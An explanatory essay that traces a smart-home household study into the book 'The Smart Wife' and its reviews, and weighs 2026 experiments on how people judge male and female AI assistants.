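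The authors want designers to limit the opportunities for controlling behaviour and to give vulnerable people more independence, as Rachel's door entry did. Everyone in a home should know how its devices are being used, agree to it, and be able to operate them safely. David's secret monitoring of his children would not meet this standard. The authors place the responsibility on designers, through regulation or ethical guidelines. Wanting everyone to understand the devices may conflict with their call for less digital housekeeping. A device that needs no attention is easier to live with but also easier to forget, and the people it records may never learn what it does.

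Later research supports the claim about unequal control. In one household Aagaard studied, John owned the account behind the voice assistant, and only he could configure it. He had programmed it to call him "Lord and Master". In another, Nadia asked Erik to change the lights for her. Erik said, "What I started up, I get to control myself."

The Danish women still had some power. Many had the control apps on their own phones, and the men generally considered a partner's approval essential before buying anything. Susanne used her phone every night to check that the front door was locked, and she valued the sense of control. These women had more influence over what came into the home than over how it ran afterwards. Aagaard calls this a power imbalance but describes no abuse.

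In a more recent study, *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), He, Lei and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain about smart cameras and speakers in their employers' homes and their own. Most participants controlled their own devices at home, but in many of their households men managed the settings and permissions while women were what the researchers call "passenger" users. One participant's father was the only person who could delete or share the family's camera recordings. The participant explained that "he sees himself as the head of the family". Another described a home where people sometimes glanced at each other through the camera but secret monitoring would have gone against their values. The researchers did not inspect any of the devices.

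In the most serious account in that study, a live-in nanny said she had seen a colleague slapped after their employer watched her on camera using her phone and demanded to check it. When the employer later asked for the nanny's own phone, she handed it over at once. Her story shows how a camera can add to the power of someone who is already violent, especially over a person who depends on them for work and a place to live. A partner who depends on an abuser for money or housing could be in a similar position, but the interviews do not establish that.

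He and colleagues also summarise earlier research with domestic violence survivors who had lived in smart homes. Survivors had trouble detecting and stopping abuse through the devices, partly because they couldn't tell what the devices were doing, and partly because ownership was shared and legal and practical support was weak. These findings are a good reason to make devices easier for everyone in a home to understand. But the participants had already suffered abuse, so the research can't be used to estimate how likely abuse is in a home like John's, where one person holds the account.

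## How did the study feed into "The Smart Wife"?

A year after the CHI paper, two of its five authors published a book that shifted the focus from the people who buy smart devices to the character of the devices. In *The Smart Wife*, Strengers and Kennedy (2020) argue that technology companies have modelled voice assistants and many robots on a stereotypical housewife. Their main prototype is the white, middle-class American wife of the 1950s, who is cheerful, compliant and always available.

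They attribute the demand for such devices to a "wife drought". More women have paid jobs and fewer people marry, but somebody still has to do the work that wives did unpaid. In *Male-Order Brides*, an extract that ran in Slate, they describe "the slow death of the wife" and her comeback as feminised artificial intelligence. The team had already used the phrase "wife drought" in the title of an early article in The Conversation. That article drew on the analysis of articles and marketing, so the idea seems to have come more from how the industry presents the smart home than from the household visits. The CHI paper never uses the term "smart wife".

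The term "smart wife" has two definitions, which cover slightly different devices. *Voice assistants*, another extract by Kennedy and Strengers, applies it to connected or robotic things designed for the domestic duties that traditionally fell to wives. *Smart wife in crisis*, a 2020 essay by Strengers, also requires the technology to be feminised and to have a housewife's traits. A robot vacuum cleaner with no voice meets the first definition but may not meet the second. Alexa easily meets the second, but it does little housework beyond tasks such as keeping a shopping list or turning off a light.

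### What carried over from the households

Paxling, who reviewed *The Smart Wife* in the journal Tecnoscienza, says the authors' own evidence consists of interviews and tours in Australian households, interviews with people in the Australian industry, and an analysis of articles and promotional videos. This closely matches the three parts of the project behind the CHI paper. Paxling also says the authors use their research on early adopters to show that men did most of the digital housekeeping. The book therefore almost certainly draws on the 31 households, though the match doesn't show how many of them appear in it.

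The finding about men and upkeep has a second source. According to Monash Lens' *Help or hindrance?*, an article about the book from Strengers's university, Strengers and Kennedy had found in "separate research projects" that men usually set up the devices and liked playing with them. Kennedy did not make any of the visits for the 2019 study, and her project was presumably the 2015 broadband study.

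The researchers had also asked about gendered voice assistants in the CHI paper. Angela, the single mother who ran an online company, gave the clearest answer. Strengers and colleagues report that the feminine voices of her assistants at home and at work disturbed her as a feminist. She changed them to a man's voice because she didn't want her two young sons to learn that cleaning and administration are women's jobs.

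Angela's worry is very close to the book's, but she is the only participant whom the paper describes as objecting to the voices. Ken and April, by contrast, called Alexa their "best friend". Changing the voice also addresses only part of Strengers's objection. She told Monash Lens that the problem was "not necessarily that she's a female" but that assistants around the world all portray one eager-to-please type of woman. An assistant with a male voice could be just as servile, although it would no longer teach Angela's sons to associate servility with women.

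Strengers also told Monash Lens a story from the fieldwork that does not appear in the CHI paper. While she was interviewing people at home, an assistant with a female voice would sometimes answer her question or join in the conversation. The householders often apologised for the assistant being "glitchy" or less smart than they had hoped. Strengers was fascinated that people blamed the female persona, even as a joke, rather than the designers. She had been studying the devices' usefulness and environmental impact when she became interested in their gender. BroadAgenda's *Alexa and Siri?* (2020) tells the story in the first person, but it is a reworked version of the Monash Lens article, so it adds no independent support.

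The story is a believable account of how Strengers became interested in the subject, but it is weak evidence about sexism. She gives no count of the apologies and quotes none of them. People also apologise to visitors for barking dogs and ringing phones. To find out whether the female voice mattered, she would have needed to compare these apologies with what people said when a male-voiced assistant interrupted.

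Strengers and Kennedy expand on this habit in a chapter called "Bitches with Glitches". Paxling says the chapter connects the way people talk about faulty assistants to a long history of treating women's bodies and minds as imperfect. Digital Trends reports that Strengers and Kennedy see blaming a device rather than the people who program it as a symptom of a larger problem.

The idea that convenience can raise expectations, as Angela had feared, also carried over. Kennedy told the Institute for Gender and the Economy, a research centre at the Rotman business school, that a smart wife "brings the assumption that you should be more organized".

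Strengers and her co-authors had also warned in the paper that people might not take smart devices seriously if they saw them as a "toy" for men. The book has a chapter called "Boys and Their Toys", in which, according to Paxling, the authors argue that treating technology as a male domain harms men as well as women because of the expectations of masculinity it creates.

### What the book added

Much of the book covers topics that the household study did not. Strengers and Kennedy name four of the eight chapters after fictional or real machines, beginning with Rosie, the robot maid in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*. Many people name their robot vacuum cleaners Rosie, and according to Monash Lens, she inspired the Roomba. Strengers thinks the industry has been trying to build a housekeeper who can do everything, and that people may be disappointed that real devices are not Rosie.

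The authors use Pepper, a humanoid robot of ambiguous gender, to discuss why designers make robots cute. People can feel threatened by a machine that seems too human, and some roboticists have made theirs childlike so that people will want to look after them. The authors also discuss robots that care for people, particularly in Japan, where the population is ageing. Strengers accepts that some of these machines are useful but says they can't fully replace the emotional and social care that people give. She worries that such technology may halt progress towards sharing care and housework more fairly between men and women.

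The chapter on Harmony, a sex robot, is the furthest removed from the study's 31 homes. Strengers says sex robots resemble voice assistants in their servile personalities and voice software. She also says that most men who buy sex robots want companionship, not only sex. Paxling reports that the authors fear violence towards these robots could harm women, but see some advantages in the robots if designers build in affirmative consent, meaning the robot has to agree.

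The authors also look beyond the 1950s American model. In Paxling's summary, assistants in China, India, Japan and South Korea tend to resemble a young, timid and sexualised woman or girl. This makes "smart wife" a looser category than the main thesis suggests, because the girlish character and the capable housewife are different stereotypes that mainly share being feminine and submissive.

Strengers and Kennedy explain the stereotype by pointing to who makes the devices. They write that men held between 77 and 83 percent of technical jobs at Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and General Electric, and just over 63 percent at Amazon. Women therefore had less say in the design, but the figures don't show that more women would have produced a different assistant. Amazon had the lowest share of men of the six, yet it made Alexa, which Strengers and Kennedy call the world's most popular smart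 wife.

In the final chapter they propose a "reboot", set out in a "manifesta". They want designers to loosen the link between assistants and conventional femininity, more women to work in technology, and companies to adopt ethical guidelines and build in affirmative consent. There is some precedent for companies making such changes. According to Monash Lens, Apple's Siri stopped answering sexual remarks with "I would blush if I could" after widespread criticism.

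### From wider uptake to criticism of the product

"Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home" ended with advice to designers on what "ensuring greater uptake" would require, and in Monash University's press release Strengers called the potential for uptake "huge". But she and her co-authors had also written that their findings were "not an open endorsement of these technologies". Strengers and Kennedy therefore made a reservation from the end of the paper the subject of their book, rather than reversing their position.

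The new emphasis changes how some of the paper's advice looks. The researchers had suggested more products to help women with scheduling and hosting. In the book, an agreeable, female-voiced assistant that helps a woman run her household is a smart wife. A designer who followed the paper's advice but kept the usual female voice and agreeable manner could make the kind of product the book criticises.

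*The Smart Wife* also focuses much more on the companies. In *Smart wife in crisis*, written during the coronavirus pandemic, Strengers argues that a likeable feminine manner hides a business interest in collecting people's data and selling them things. Alexa may help someone who is isolated, but it also serves Amazon. This criticism would still apply if Alexa spoke in a man's voice, so it is an objection to the business model. The gender argument adds a testable psychological claim, that a soothing female voice makes people less wary.

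The conflict with wider uptake is sharpest in the chapter on Alexa, where Strengers and Kennedy discuss ecofeminism, which links the exploitation of nature to the subordination of women. They cite Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's *Anatomy of an AI System*, a 2018 map of the mining, labour and data behind a single Amazon Echo. Paxling notes that Strengers and Kennedy apply this criticism to their own plan, because putting more technology into more homes is incompatible with an ecofeminist view. In response, they reject smart wives "as a universally good idea" but ask for improvements to the ones that are coming anyway.

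That compromise is workable but gives little guidance about when a household should go without the devices. The authors told the Institute for Gender and the Economy that expecting people to give them up completely was unrealistic, and that the pressure should fall on companies and regulators. They also took their case to one of those companies, discussing the book in a "Talks at Google" interview, as Nickels (2021) reports in *Why smart home devices need a feminist reboot*.

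### What reviewers made of it

Rottenberg (2020), a scholar of feminism who reviewed *The Smart Wife* for Times Higher Education, found its critique "trenchant – if somewhat predictable". She wasn't surprised that companies had feminised devices meant for housework. She valued the book for showing how new technology reinforces an old habit of undervaluing domestic work and care. She noted that the authors don't want to get rid of smart wives or abolish "exploitative neoliberal capitalism", and thought they made a good case for trying to reform the devices.

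Rachel Maines, a historian of technology, was much less convinced. In her review for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2023), she objected that the book has a lot of speculation about what might happen and "very little substance" on how to measure what has happened. She doubted that anyone had enough baseline data to say that feminised devices make people treat each other worse, and noted that people swore at machines long before the machines could talk.

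Maines also asked why the authors never compare home robots with the industrial robots that build cars. She asked whether swearing at a factory robot would put human car workers at risk if the robot spoke in a feminine voice. She accepted the "solid evidence" for other dangers of smart homes, such as stalking and invasions of privacy, but didn't see how a feminist reboot would reduce them.

Her point about measurement seems right, and it applies to the book's most serious claim, that the way people treat feminised machines affects how they treat women. However, her father-in-law's habits are no better as evidence than the householders' apologies. Her objection also doesn't apply to the claim that companies built the devices around a stereotype, since historians can establish that from scripts, marketing and designers' accounts without measuring any harm. In 2020, before her review, the authors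 had made a more modest defence, saying they were not calling all digital helpers "terrible and a waste of time". That answers a charge of hostility to technology, but not one of missing data.

The 31 households can support only a small part of the book. They are good evidence that men ran the equipment in some early adopters' homes, and that at least one woman minded the female voices enough to change them. Visits to buyers can't establish what designers had in mind, so the book has to rely on the industry interviews and the articles for its claim about the 1950s housewife. The CHI paper doesn't discuss sex robots. Because the researchers didn't track how people treated women before and after the devices arrived, evidence from the households can't be used to answer Maines.

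### Do people judge an assistant by its gender?

Two experiments from 2026 measured how people respond to male and female assistants. In *Gender and Task Alignment*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) asked participants to evaluate assistants that appeared male or female and did a stereotypically masculine or feminine task. Participants found very feminine assistants most credible (competent, trustworthy and well-meaning) on feminine tasks and least credible on masculine ones. The task made no such difference to the credibility of masculine assistants, and participants did not prefer female assistants overall.

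This partly contradicts the usual commercial reasoning. Strengers says that companies chose female voices partly because most people find them comforting, but that didn't make the voices more credible in general. A company might still gain by feminizing an assistant that mostly helps with shopping lists and family schedules. It would then profit from the stereotype that Strengers and Kennedy want to break, which is a reason to doubt that companies will reboot the smart wife without pressure.

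The other experiment, from the University of Limerick, put 189 knowledge workers in a virtual-reality office with three AI agents. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Agents Successfully Recreate the Gender Pay Gap*, reports that one was a text chatbot, one looked like a robot, and one looked human and was either male ("Johan") or female ("Johanna"). All three functioned identically. The workers rated the agents and decided how much to pay them. On average, they gave Johan about 10 percent more than Johanna. They also perceived Johan as more human-like.

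The researchers interviewed 34 of the workers, and 30 said an assistant's gender would make no difference to their trust or the reward they gave. Three said they might be biased, and one reported trusting women less. More preferred a female-presenting assistant than a male or neutral one. People can apparently be more comfortable with a female assistant and still value its work less. The Australian researchers could easily have missed a bias of this kind in the household study, because they relied on what people told them.

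Both experiments support the idea that people apply gender stereotypes to machines. However, virtual colleagues with bodies are quite different from a speaker in a kitchen, and the pay gap comes from one pair of characters, who may have differed in ways other than gender. Neither experiment tests whether feminised machines also affect how people treat women. To test that, researchers would have to assign people to live with assistants that differ only in gender and then compare how those people behave towards women.

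Dellinger wrote in October 2026 that companies present most virtual assistants, including Siri and Alexa, as female characters, though he gave no breakdown of default voices by product. The choice of default voice still matters because it mostly affects people who never change it. Angela changed hers, but she was also willing to spend time on support forums for every device she owned.
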